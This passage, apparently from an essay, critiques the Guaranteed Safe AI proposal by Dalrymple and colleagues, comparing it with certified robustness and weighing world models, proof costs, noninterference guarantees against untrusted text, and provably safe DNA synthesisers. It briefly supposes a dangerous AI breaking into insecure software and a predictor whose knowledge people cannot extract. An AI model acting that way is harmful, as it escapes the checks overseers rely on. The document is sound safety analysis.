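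Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They add that if an AI can plan well enough to be seriously dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

Their first point is right, and certified robustness shows why it matters. Critics could identify attacks outside the norm because researchers had stated the norm. But the assumption was unrealistic, and years of better proofs didn't change that. The second point is weaker, because an AI could have an accurate model that people can't read or check. This is close to the vault problem, where the predictor has information about the diamond that people can't extract.

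#### Whether the cost could fall

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of the work of writing specifications and proofs. People wouldn't have to trust the AI that found a proof, because a program of a few hundred lines could check it. The success of vibecheck, the verifier that its developers built with an AI coding tool, is an early sign that AI can make verification tools easier to build. If proofs took less work and computation to produce, the comparison with certified robustness would be weaker, because the computation needed for certificates has been a persistent problem there. People would still need an accurate world model and a definition of harm.

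Some narrow guarantees may be worth having even without a model of the wider world. The noninterference proof for AI agents specifies only that untrusted text must not influence trusted results, and its main drawback is that this rules out some tasks. A company can decide whether its own product can do without those tasks.

Dalrymple and colleagues also list DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens as a near-term goal. Such a machine could be useful, but a proof based on a list of forbidden sequences wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Like an image certificate, the proof could be correct but rely on a specification that is too narrow.

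Commenters on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* raised a similar concern about the wider programme. One called most of the proposals immature or "vaporware" but thought parts were worth saving, especially the use of AI to secure software. Another objection in the discussion was that better software security would be welcome but isn't really an AI safety agenda. It could still contribute to safety, because secure software would be harder for a dangerous AI to break into. But a proof that a translated program is correct isn't evidence that anyone can specify or prove the safety of an AI that advises patients or runs a household.
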